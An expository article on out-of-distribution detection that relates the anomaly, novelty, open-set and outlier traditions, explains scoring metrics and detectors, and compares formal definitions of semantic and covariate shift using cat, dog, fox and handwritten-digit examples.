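# Anomaly, novelty, open-set and out-of-distribution detection: how the four problems fit together

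## Five research traditions and what a detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of deciding whether an input is unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. Researchers have studied this problem, or close relatives of it, under at least five names: outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection. The names come from different fields and decades, and people often use them interchangeably. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, both surveyed the whole family and complained that the fields had developed separately. Salehi and colleagues give the example of training a detector with outliers borrowed from another dataset. Researchers call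 this "outlier exposure" in one field and "background modeling" in another, and a form of semi-supervised anomaly detection is very similar, yet researchers in each field treated the idea as new.

A classifier that has learned to label daytime photographs as "cat" or "dog" receives three new pictures: a fox, a cat at night, and a dog in a file so corrupted that half the image is coloured noise. Which should a detector flag?

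A detector should clearly flag the fox, because either label would be wrong. The night photograph does have a correct label, and an engineer who wants a classifier that works at all hours would rather get "cat" than a refusal. Refusal is better in other settings, and Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a model may need to reject anything that departs from its training data. Whether the corrupted dog photograph is worth flagging depends on the user. Someone sorting pet photographs may not care, but the person who maintains the camera cares more about that alarm than about one for the fox.

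The five traditions give different answers about pictures like these, largely because each began with a different practical problem.

### Where the names come from

The study of outliers belongs to statistics and is by far the oldest of the five traditions. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, trace it to work by Edgeworth in 1887. The statistician Frank Grubbs (1950), in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, tabulated how far the most extreme value in a normal sample strays from the mean by chance. Salehi and colleagues start the history in 1969, with a later article by Grubbs. That article defined an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs", and later writers kept the definition.

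To test whether a value deviates "markedly", statisticians need a number. In *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, Grubbs (1974) took ten measurements of the breaking strength of copper wire, in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The mean is 575.2 and the standard deviation 8.70, so the suspicious 596 lies (596 − 575.2) / 8.70 = 2.39 standard deviations above the mean. In a clean sample of ten from a normal distribution, the largest value would be that far above the mean less than 5% of the time, and Grubbs concluded that somebody should investigate the measurement. He then ran Dixon's quicker test, which compares gaps between neighbouring values. It gives 0.462, below the 5% cut-off of 0.477, so 596 is an outlier by the first test but not by the second. There is no separate set of good wires for comparison, so each measurement is tested against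 a sample that includes it, and 596 raises the mean used in the first test.

One-class classification and novelty detection arose because abnormal examples are scarce. An engineer who monitors a machine can record normal running for as long as she likes, but most possible faults have never happened, and nobody wants to cause them to collect data. The remedy is to learn a boundary around the normal class alone. Minter appears to have been the first to write about "single-class classification", in 1975. Moya and colleagues introduced the term "one-class classification" in 1993, and Bishop was using "novelty detection" by 1994. "Novelty" is also a friendlier term for an unusual input. Chandola and colleagues point out that analysts typically add a novel pattern to the normal model once they have found it, as with a new topic of discussion in a newsgroup.

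Anomaly detection developed around fraud, network intrusion and equipment faults. The 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues defines anomalies as patterns that do not conform to "a well defined notion of normal behavior", and lists near-synonyms from different application areas (discordant observations, exceptions, aberrations, surprises, peculiarities, contaminants). Their examples show that an analyst has to specify what counts as normal, because the data point alone does not determine it. For a shopper who usually spends 100 dollars a week and 1,000 in Christmas week, spending 1,000 is normal at Christmas but anomalous in July.

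Open-set recognition is younger and comes from computer vision. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (July 2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed that almost all experiments in the field tested systems only on classes seen in training, which they called "closed set" recognition. They proposed "open set" recognition as more realistic, since a vision system in use will meet classes absent from its training data. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult applied the idea to deep networks, which must assign every input to a known class and can do so with high confidence even when an image is meaningless to humans.

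The term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from almost the same time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, worried about classifiers that fail silently, such as a diagnostic model that gives a confident answer on a case it should have passed to a doctor. They asked whether the classifier will get an example wrong, and whether the example comes from a different distribution from the training data. Only the second question is OOD detection, but the two are easy to confuse, and they used the same baseline method for both. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, but the difference is trivial because other authors cite the same paper under that year.

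### The closed-world assumption

The same notation works for all five traditions: X stands for inputs (photographs) and Y for labels ("cat", "dog"). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each input occurring with each label, so it covers both how common cats are and what photographs of cats tend to look like. The closed-world assumption is that test examples are drawn independently from the same P(X,Y) as the training data. If it holds, a model's score on held-out test photographs is a fair guide to its performance in use.

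The fox and the night-time cat both break the assumption. The fox's label is outside the known set (semantic shift), while the cat's label is still in the set but its appearance has changed (covariate shift).

Papers use "closed set" in different senses. Scheirer and colleagues (2013) call a test closed set if every test class appeared in training, even if the lighting differs. Salehi and colleagues (2021) use "closed-set assumption" for the stronger requirement that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The cat at night meets the first condition but not the second.

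### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

Almost every detector in this literature combines a score with a threshold. The score is a single number that indicates how familiar an input looks, and the detector rejects inputs that score below the threshold. Grubbs's 2.39 is such a score with the sign reversed, so that high means strange, and his critical value is the threshold. The choice of sign is only a convention. From here on, a high score means familiar, and "in-distribution" (ID) means whatever the detector should treat as familiar.

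A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID ones. Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Accept any score of at least | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

Researchers who compare detectors usually want a measure that does not depend on one choice of threshold. The standard one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold changes. More simply, AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. Only the ID input at 0.4 and the OOD input at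 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 19/20 = 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The other common grade, FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance), is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold is 0.4 and the detector also accepts one of the four OOD inputs, giving an FPR95 of 25%. Without the ID input at 0.4, the FPR95 would fall to zero, while the AUROC would rise only from 0.95 to 1. FPR95 can therefore differ widely between detectors with similar AUROCs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, reported a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

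AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is the "positive" class, but FPR95 is not. If FPR95 is defined as the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold in the example must be above 0.5, and the result is one in five instead of one in four.

A more serious problem is that neither grade depends on how common OOD inputs are, and in use they may be very rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD and a detector with an FPR95 of 25% runs at the corresponding threshold. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 75. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, or 4,995, so roughly one alarm in 68 is real. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does take the proportions into account. When they used their method to pick out the mistakes of a handwritten-digit classifier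 that erred on 1.69% of its test images, the AUROC was 97% but the precision-recall area for errors was only 48%.

### Three scores

Three scores recur throughout the OOD literature. All of them work on a classifier that somebody has already trained.

**Maximum softmax probability.** The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs add up to one like probabilities. The score is the largest output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline.

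The top probability is a poor measure of confidence. A digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It still works as a score because real digits tend to get even higher values, and the AUROC for separating digits from that noise was 90%. The method works less well when the unfamiliar data resembles the familiar data. A model trained to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, and from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of work on open-world recognition, also raises an objection of principle: uncertain inputs are not the same as unknown ones, and unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. For example, the fox gets a high score if it looks very dog-like to the cat-and-dog classifier.

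**Maximum logit.** This score is the classifier's largest logit, without the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where many classes look alike and the softmax splits probability among them. Suppose a classifier has three classes, two similar cat breeds and dogs, and an ordinary cat gets logits of 8, 8 and 0. Its top softmax probability is only 0.50 because the two breeds split the total. A fox, which belongs to none of the classes, gets logits of 0, 0 and 3 and a top probability of 0.91, so the softmax score rates it as more familiar than the cat. The maximum logit is 8 for the cat and 3 for the fox, which correctly ranks the cat as more familiar.

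The measured gains fit that reasoning fairly well. Average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a scene dataset with many overlapping categories, and from 85.2% to 87.2% on the thousand object classes of ImageNet-1K. It barely changed on the ten well-separated classes of CIFAR-10 (90.08% to 90.22%). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) still describe the score as the simplest and most powerful method, and they report a 6.73% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from combining it with some of the other large logits.

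**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, left the outputs alone and looked at the features, the long list of numbers f(x) that the network computes for an input x just before its final layer. They took the mean μ_c of those features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features spread around the means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

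M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

With one class and one feature, this reduces to minus the square of Grubbs's statistic, except that the mean and standard deviation come from training data rather than from the sample being tested.

Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the SVHN image dataset as OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the softmax baseline detected 32.5% of the OOD images, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5%, and ODIN 86.6%. The method's best-known result, 96.4%, required two additions: a small perturbation of each input that raises its score, and a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples. Much of the method's performance therefore comes from these additions.

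It is also not fully settled why the distance works. Lee's team based it on the assumption that each class forms its own Gaussian cloud in feature space, but *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that fitting a single cloud to the whole training set, without class information, detects OOD inputs almost as well. If that holds generally, the score picks up unusual features of any sort, and a low value does not show whether the picture is of a fox or a cat in the dark.

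## Semantic shift and covariate shift

The fox and the night-time cat can get the same low score, but the fox shows semantic shift (a new class) and the cat shows covariate shift (a known class that looks different). In statistics, covariates are input variables.

In words, almost everyone in the field agrees on this distinction. In formulas they do not, and several published formulas describe a different shift from the one their authors had in mind. A small example shows where they part. The training data are daytime photographs of cats and dogs, half each. The classifier then goes to work in one of four places:

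- **Cats and dogs by night**, still half each. This is covariate shift.
- **Foxes by day.** This is semantic shift.
- **Foxes by night.** Both shifts occur together.
- **Cats and dogs by day, but 90% cats and 10% dogs.** This is label shift. The proportions have changed, but no single image is new.

A good formal definition should reproduce this sorting.

### Definitions through the frequency of labels

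Every definition below compares some part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) before and after the change. P(X) is the distribution of images, regardless of label. P(Y) is the distribution of labels, which is 50% cat and 50% dog in the training data. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular image, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images within a given class.

Yang and colleagues use the two simplest parts. In their definition, covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y) alone, while semantic shift changes P(Y) and, with it, P(X). The second change follows from the first because the images are a mixture of what each class produces:

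P(x) = Σ_y P(x|y) P(y)

Changing the mix of classes changes the collection of images. The night-time photographs fit the definition well because half of them still show cats. The daytime foxes fit it too, because the share of foxes goes from none of the images to all of them.

The formula counts the 90/10 deployment as semantic shift because P(Y) has moved from 50/50, although a detector that looks at one photograph at a time has nothing to reject. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift" as if the two were the same. Their text, however, requires that OOD samples share no labels with the training data, which the formula does not. The formula also does not distinguish foxes by day from foxes by night, since P(Y) and P(X) change in both cases.

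Other papers use the same loose formula. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y) that often introduces new categories or alters existing ones, so the definition also covers redefined classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining semantic shift in terms of the set of labels instead of their frequencies. An input shows semantic shift if its label is in the test label set but not in the training label set. The paper leaves out label shift on the ground that it mostly reflects how people curate data, for example by reweighting or mislabelling classes.

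### The older definitions of dataset shift

Machine learning researchers had terms for these changes before OOD detection existed. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. Covariate shift is the case in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.

Amos Storkey's chapter in that book illustrates it with smoking. Let X be a person's recent smoking habits and Y whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, so P(X) changes, but the risk for somebody with given habits, P(Y|X), stays the same (Storkey sets passive smoking and confounding factors aside). He concludes that a model with the correct P(Y|X) needs no adjustment. Other researchers recommend giving more weight to training examples that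 resemble the new inputs, which can help when the model is too simple to express the true relationship. Both approaches aim to predict well after the change, and under covariate shift in this sense a correct prediction always exists. The term therefore suited vision researchers who wanted a name for changes that leave the correct label the same, such as photographing cats at night.

The definitions collected in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) were already inconsistent. Most required P(Y|X) to stay fixed under covariate shift, but Cieslak and Chawla had defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X). Another team had published two definitions in one article that were not equivalent.

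Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed to sort problems by the direction of causation before naming the shift. In credit card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the inputs cause the label (X→Y). In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so the label causes the inputs (Y→X). Their definitions are:

| Name | What changes | What stays fixed | Where it can occur |
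|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | X→Y |
| Prior probability shift (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Y→X |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | X→Y |
| Concept shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | Y→X |

The 90/10 deployment shows why the causal condition is useful. If every photograph is clear, the probability that a given photograph shows a cat is either 1 or 0, whatever the proportions. P(Y|X) is therefore unchanged, while P(X) has changed because cat photographs are now more common. Without the causal condition, the deployment satisfies the formulas for both label shift and covariate shift. The formulas would distinguish the two only if some photographs were ambiguous. For example, a blurred silhouette that cats and dogs produce equally often has a 50% chance of being a cat in the training data and a 90% chance in the 90/10 deployment, so P(Y|X) changes.

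The causal condition makes it unclear which kind of shift the night-time photographs show. An animal causes its own photograph, so the task can be read as Y→X, where covariate shift cannot occur. On this reading, the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same while the appearance of each class changes, which is concept shift in the table. The task can also be read as X→Y, because an annotator looks at the photograph and then writes down a label, and the change is then covariate shift, its usual name. Both readings are reasonable, so the standard example of covariate shift in computer vision counts as covariate shift only if the labels are taken to come from the annotator.

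The table has no row for the fox because these definitions assume a fixed list of classes. The closest match is label shift in which one class starts with probability zero. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the term this way in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and they group label shift and concept shift under semantic shift. Their formula for label shift is the usual one, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed, but their diagram shows a third class appearing next to two known ones. The formula does not strictly cover the diagram, because P(X|Y) is undefined for foxes in a training set without them and so cannot stay fixed.

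Readers therefore have to check what each paper means by "label shift", and also by "covariate shift". *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) describes covariate shift as the appearance of environment features that were absent from training. In its formula, the distribution of graphs within each class stays fixed while the overall distribution of graphs changes. By the mixture equation above, that can happen only if the class proportions change, so the formula describes label shift. New environment features would change the distribution of graphs within each class, which the formula keeps fixed.

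### Can P(Y|X) define a new class?

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives two definitions of semantic shift. In the definition given with its experimental set-up, P(C|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, where C is the class. This is concept shift as Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it for X→Y problems. An example is an animal shelter that receives the same photographs as before but starts recording wolfdogs as "wolf" instead of "dog". The definition does not cover new classes, because the arrival of fox photographs, which were absent from training, changes P(X). None of the four deployments satisfies the definition.

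*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) drops the condition on P(X). It defines semantic shift as any change in P(Y|X), whether or not the distribution of images also changes, so the definition covers its example, which is also a fox shown to a dog-and-cat classifier. In the 2012 scheme, Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned cases where both change only for completeness, and considered them impossible to solve at the time. Detection requires less than prediction, since a system can reject a fox without knowing what to call it.

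The relaxed definition still depends on what P(Y|X) was for fox photographs during training, and that quantity may not exist. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a conditional probability such as P(Y|X) has a unique value only inside the support of P(X), which is roughly the region where inputs can occur. Outside it, one can assign any value without changing the training distribution, because that distribution gives those inputs no weight. If deployment inputs fall outside the training support, an average of the difference between the old and new P(Y|X) can therefore take arbitrary values, and no amount of training data will determine it. Chen and Xia direct this criticism at existing error bounds for models under shift, but it applies equally to definitions of semantic shift that use the same quantity.

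Covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay unchanged, but if the training distribution contains no night-time photographs, it does not define P(Y|X) for a cat at night. People accept that P(Y|X) is unchanged there because they know that an animal remains a cat after sunset. That knowledge amounts to a rule for labelling images that nobody has yet collected, and whether P(Y|X) changes for a fox depends entirely on which labels the rule permits. If the rule is "call each animal what it is", a fox photograph would have been labelled "fox" during training too, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and foxes by day become a case of covariate shift. If the training-time rule was "call it a cat or a dog", the fox would have received one of those labels, so P(Y|X) changes when it is later labelled "fox".

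Chen and Xia's remedy is to compare neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They use entropic optimal transport, which pairs training images with deployment images so that the total distance between paired images is small, with a penalty term that makes the pairing unique. The concept shift is then the average difference between the labels of paired images. It is always defined because each image lies inside the support of its own distribution.

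To apply the measure to the cat, dog and fox deployments, let the distance between two labels be 1 if they name different animals and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the penalty term is small and that a cat at night is closer in image distance to a cat by day than to a dog by day.

| Deployment | Average label difference between partners |
|---|---|
| Cats and dogs by night | about 0 |
| Foxes by day | 1 |
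| Foxes by night | 1 |
| 90% cats, 10% dogs, by day | about 0.4 |

The score is 0.4 because cats have gone from 50% to 90% of the images, so 40% of the pairs must match a training dog with a deployed cat. The measure therefore counts a change in class proportions as partial concept shift. It also depends on the assumption about distance. In raw pixels, a dark photograph of a cat might be closer to a daytime photograph of a black dog than to one of a ginger cat, and the night-time deployment would then score well above zero. The method lets Chen and Xia bound a model's error with quantities they can estimate from samples, but it does not identify new classes.

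### Definitions through attributes

Wang and colleagues' other definition comes closer. They model an image as generated by hidden factors that also determine a list of attributes, which may be concrete (colour, texture) or abstract (the shape of a bird's beak). The label is a function of some of these attributes, written Y_S. The others, written Y_C, can vary without changing the label. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of Y_S, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of Y_C. Their example is a car whose vision system has learned to recognise other cars by day. A bicycle changes Y_S, and driving at night changes Y_C.

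For the cat-and-dog classifier, Y_S includes the shape of the muzzle and ears, and Y_C includes the light. The two can vary independently, so this definition, unlike the one based on P(Y), separates foxes by day (only Y_S changes) from foxes by night (both change). It still wrongly counts the 90/10 deployment as a semantic shift, because a higher proportion of cats changes the distribution of muzzles and ears. The definition would avoid this error if it counted a shift as semantic only when the deployment contains a combination of Y_S values that belongs to no training class.

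The definitions sort the four deployments as follows.

| Deployment | Does P(Y) change? | Does P(Y given X) change with P(X) fixed? | Which attributes change in distribution? | Is any label outside the known set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs by night | No | No | Y_C | No |
| Foxes by day | Yes | No | Y_S | Yes |
| Foxes by night | Yes | No | Y_S and Y_C | Yes |
| 90% cats, 10% dogs, by day | Yes | No | Y_S | No |

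Recovering the sorting at the start of the section requires the last column to identify new classes and the Y_C entries to identify changes of appearance. Wang and colleagues say that no framing of distribution shift is uniquely the best. They defend theirs partly because training makes a classifier sensitive to Y_S and insensitive to Y_C, so it should react differently to the two shifts. Testing whether detectors do so requires experiments that separate the two shifts.

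Anomaly detection researchers make a similar distinction without using probabilities. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) follows a 2021 survey by Ruff and colleagues in separating low-level from high-level anomalies. Low-level, or sensory, anomalies are irregularities in features such as edges and textures, for example a fracture in a material. High-level, or semantic, anomalies belong to a different class from the normal data, for example any object other than a cat when the normal class is "cat". Yang and colleagues treat sensory anomalies as covariate shift and semantic anomalies as semantic shift.

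The distinction between high-level and low-level features only partly matches the one between semantic and covariate shift, because the first concerns the kind of feature and the second concerns relevance to the label. If all the training cats were photographed in living rooms, a photo of a cat on a boat differs in a high-level feature, the setting, but this is covariate shift because the animal is still a cat. Conversely, a classifier of fabric types relies on texture to tell them apart, so a low-level change can produce a new class, which is semantic shift.

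### The label set draws the line

Under the attribute definition, which attributes belong to Y_S depends on the labels someone chose. This dependence is often hard to see in the other formulas.

If the same photographs are labelled "mammal" or "not mammal" instead of "cat" or "dog", every training photograph shows a mammal, and the foxes by day are no longer a new class. P(Y) is 100% mammal in both training and deployment, while P(X) differs, so the deployment is now covariate shift by Yang and colleagues' definition. The muzzle and ears that distinguished a fox from a dog now belong to Y_C instead of Y_S. Foxes by night previously showed both shifts and now show only covariate shift. The 90/10 deployment also changes category, because the proportions of "mammal" and "not mammal" are the same as in training.

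Changing the labels can also turn a covariate shift into a semantic one, and vice versa. Suppose the task is to say when a photograph was taken and the only labels so far are "morning" and "afternoon". A cat at night now belongs to a new class and a fox in the morning to a known one, even though the images are the same as in the original example.

In real applications, too, the choice of labels determines whether an input belongs to a new class. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic-sign detector built for European roads that encounters a Chinese sign. If the labels are sign designs, a Chinese stop sign belongs to a new class. If they are instructions to the driver, it is a familiar instruction in an unfamiliar style, and the right output is "stop". Similarly, an inspection camera in a bottling plant may encounter a cracked bottle. If the only label is "bottle", or if the labels are "clear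 glass" and "green glass", the cracked bottle is an odd-looking member of a known class. If the labels are "intact" and "chipped", it belongs to a third class.

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate therefore depends on the label set as well as the images. A detector with no access to the labels, such as a model of P(X), can flag the foxes and the night-time cats as unusual but has no basis for telling which kind of shift each one is. A detector that uses a trained classifier has at least indirect access, since the labels shaped what the classifier learned. Two teams with identical photographs but different labels can correctly disagree about whether a benchmark tests semantic shift. Asking whether a system should reject covariate-shifted inputs or try to classify them only makes sense once the labels are settled.

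### Backgrounds that go with a class

Some attributes are irrelevant to the label by definition but predict it well in the training data. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with 95% of the cats indoors and 95% of the dogs on grass. In deployment, 95% of the cats are on grass and 95% of the dogs are indoors.

The background can change without turning a cat into a dog, so it belongs to Y_C. Wang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the overall distribution of Y_C, which is the same as before because half the photographs are still indoors. The distribution of Y_S has not changed either, since half the animals are still cats. By the attribute definition there has been no shift, yet a classifier that had learned to look only at the background would fall from 95% accuracy to 5%.

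The pairing of the two sets of attributes has changed, and a definition that considers each set separately does not capture this. The new pairing changes P(X), since cats on grass have gone from 2.5% of all photographs to 47.5%, so this is covariate shift under Yang and colleagues' formula. The graph data paper calls such cases "correlation shift", in which the training data contain a misleading correlation between inputs and labels that is absent at test time. Its definition also requires the overall distribution of inputs to stay the same, which is true of the backgrounds here but not of the whole photographs.

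Tamang and colleagues discuss these misleading features as a cause of failure under covariate shift. In their example, the dogs in the training images sit on grass, while the test image shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Wang and colleagues include Waterbirds, a dataset built to study this problem by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds from a scene collection, so that the setting changes but the species stay the same.

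Such correlations affect new classes too. If a classifier has learned to associate grass with dogs and sofas with cats, a fox on grass will look to it like a dog and a fox on a sofa like a cat. Both images show semantic shift, because the fox is a new class, yet the classifier may be confident because of the background. The reverse error is just as likely, with the detector flagging an ordinary cat because it is on a lawn. The formal type of shift is therefore a poor guide to what the detector reacted to.

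### Subclasses

The other hard case is an input that is new at one level of description and familiar at another. Suppose all the cats in the training data have fur, but a hairless breed appears in deployment. The label "cat" is still correct and P(Y) is unchanged, so this is covariate shift under the formulas that use P(Y). But the animal itself is different, rather than the lighting or the camera, and many people would call it a new kind of thing.

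Authors differ on whether a new variety of a normal class should be detected. Yang and colleagues use the example of a detector for things that are not hotdogs, and hold that "hotdog" should ideally be a single uniform concept, whether the hotdog is French or American. Hojjati and colleagues use horses, and count a zebra as an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) as an outlier among horses, and a breed absent from training as a novelty. Yang and colleagues' scheme would treat that new breed as an ordinary member of the normal class.

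Formally, the label set also determines whether a shift is semantic or covariate. Hair belongs to Y_C for a cat-and-dog classifier, but to Y_S for a classifier of cat breeds. Wang and colleagues test on a collection of 200 bird species, split into "seen" and "unseen", and sort the unseen species into Easy and Hard groups by how similar their visual attributes are to those of the training species. An unseen species counts as semantic shift because the labels are species. If the label were "bird", the same photographs would show a change in the make-up of a known class.

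For this reason they consider small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which have no explicit taxonomy, poorly suited to defining semantic shift. Without a hierarchy, it is unclear how far apart two classes are, or whether one is part of the other. However, a taxonomy does not determine which level matters. If a veterinary clinic's model was trained only on skin disease in animals with fur, the clinic may need to know that a hairless cat differs from the training data, even though the label "cat" is correct.

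Researchers use "near-OOD" for inputs that closely resemble the training data (a wolf, for the cat-and-dog classifier) and "far-OOD" for those that do not (a handwritten digit). These terms describe degrees of shift, not additional kinds. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies them to covariate shift, and treats the distinction mainly as one of difficulty, without a strict measure.

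## The generalized OOD detection framework

The difference between semantic and covariate shift separates only some of the five traditions. Novelty detection and open-set recognition both look for new classes, and outlier detection looks for oddities of any kind. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the kind of shift with three other distinctions. Their framework, "generalized OOD detection", treats all five traditions as special cases of one problem, which is to define an in-distribution and then find the inputs that fall outside it. They posted the framework in 2021 and published a revised version in a journal in 2024. *OpenOOD*, a public codebase for comparing detectors, uses it to organise over 30 methods from these fields.

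### Four questions

To place a task in the framework, one has to answer four questions:

1. Which shift should the detector flag, covariate or semantic?
2. Does the in-distribution contain one class or several?
3. Does the system also have to classify the ID inputs?
4. Does the detector learn from a training set and then judge new inputs, or does it receive all the observations at once?

Researchers call the train-then-test arrangement "inductive" and the all-at-once arrangement "transductive".

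Four two-way questions allow sixteen combinations, but the framework has only six named tasks. The eight transductive combinations all fall under outlier detection, because an outlier may differ from the rest through either kind of shift. Two of the eight inductive combinations make no sense, because classification needs more than one class. Another two are sensory anomaly detection, which treats the ID data as a whole however many classes it contains. Three more, all with semantic shift, are one-class novelty detection, multi-class novelty detection, and a combination that open-set recognition and OOD detection share.

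The last combination (covariate shift, several classes, classification required) has no name of its own. For example, a model might distinguish several diseases but reject scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Yang and colleagues accept that OOD detection can reasonably mean this in high-risk or privacy-sensitive work, but they describe research on detecting covariate shift as controversial, and their main definition covers only new classes.

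In the formal conditions below, P is the distribution of the ID data and P′ is the distribution of the inputs that the detector should flag. For the cat-and-dog classifier, P′ covers only the fox photographs, not the whole stream that contains them.

| Task | Shift to flag | ID classes | Classify ID inputs? | Data | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one | No | Inductive | P(X) ≠ P′(X), P(Y) = P′(Y) |
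| One-class novelty detection (semantic anomaly detection) | Semantic | One | No | Inductive | P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | Inductive | P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Inductive | P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) |
| OOD detection | Semantic | Several | Yes, with an exception | Inductive | P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | Not part of the task | Transductive | Either of the above, with P the distribution of the majority |

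Four tasks have the same formula and differ only in their answers to the other questions. The 90/10 mix of cats and dogs also fits the formula, but the definitions in words exclude it.

### One set of digits, four tasks

Yang and colleagues illustrate most of the framework with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. Their examples all use the same images and differ only in the answers to the questions.

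Suppose a detector trains only on images of the digit 3. At test time it receives images of all ten digits and should flag the other nine. Researchers then repeat the experiment with each of the other digits as the known class. This is both one-class novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection, which have the same formulation.

The terms "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" differ mostly in motive, and "novelty" is the more positive word. Some authors add that novelty detection should have no novel examples in training, while anomaly detection may have a few abnormal ones. Yang and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how the two overlap. They define semantic anomaly detection as having a single normal class, but later extend it to several classes, which makes it equivalent to novelty detection as a whole.

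Some scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, don't work when there is only one class. A classifier with a single class produces a single logit z, and its softmax output is e^z / e^z = 1 for every image, so this score cannot separate a 3 from an 8. The detector needs a description of the 3s themselves. Deep SVDD trains a network to map the 3s into a hypersphere and flags any image that lands outside it. Other methods train a network to compress and rebuild the 3s, which should make it rebuild an 8 less accurately.

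Suppose a detector trains on the digits 0 to 5, and the test set adds 6 to 9. The detector only has to label each image "known" or "unknown", so this is multi-class novelty detection. The method can still use the digit labels. For example, a researcher can train a six-way classifier, use its largest softmax output as the familiarity score, and discard the predicted digit.

If the system must also classify the digits it accepts, the same split becomes an open-set recognition task. Suppose the test set has 100 images of each digit, and a system accepts all 600 known images, rejects all 400 unknown ones, and labels every 5 as a 3. Its novelty detection is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but it classifies only 500 of the 600 known images correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

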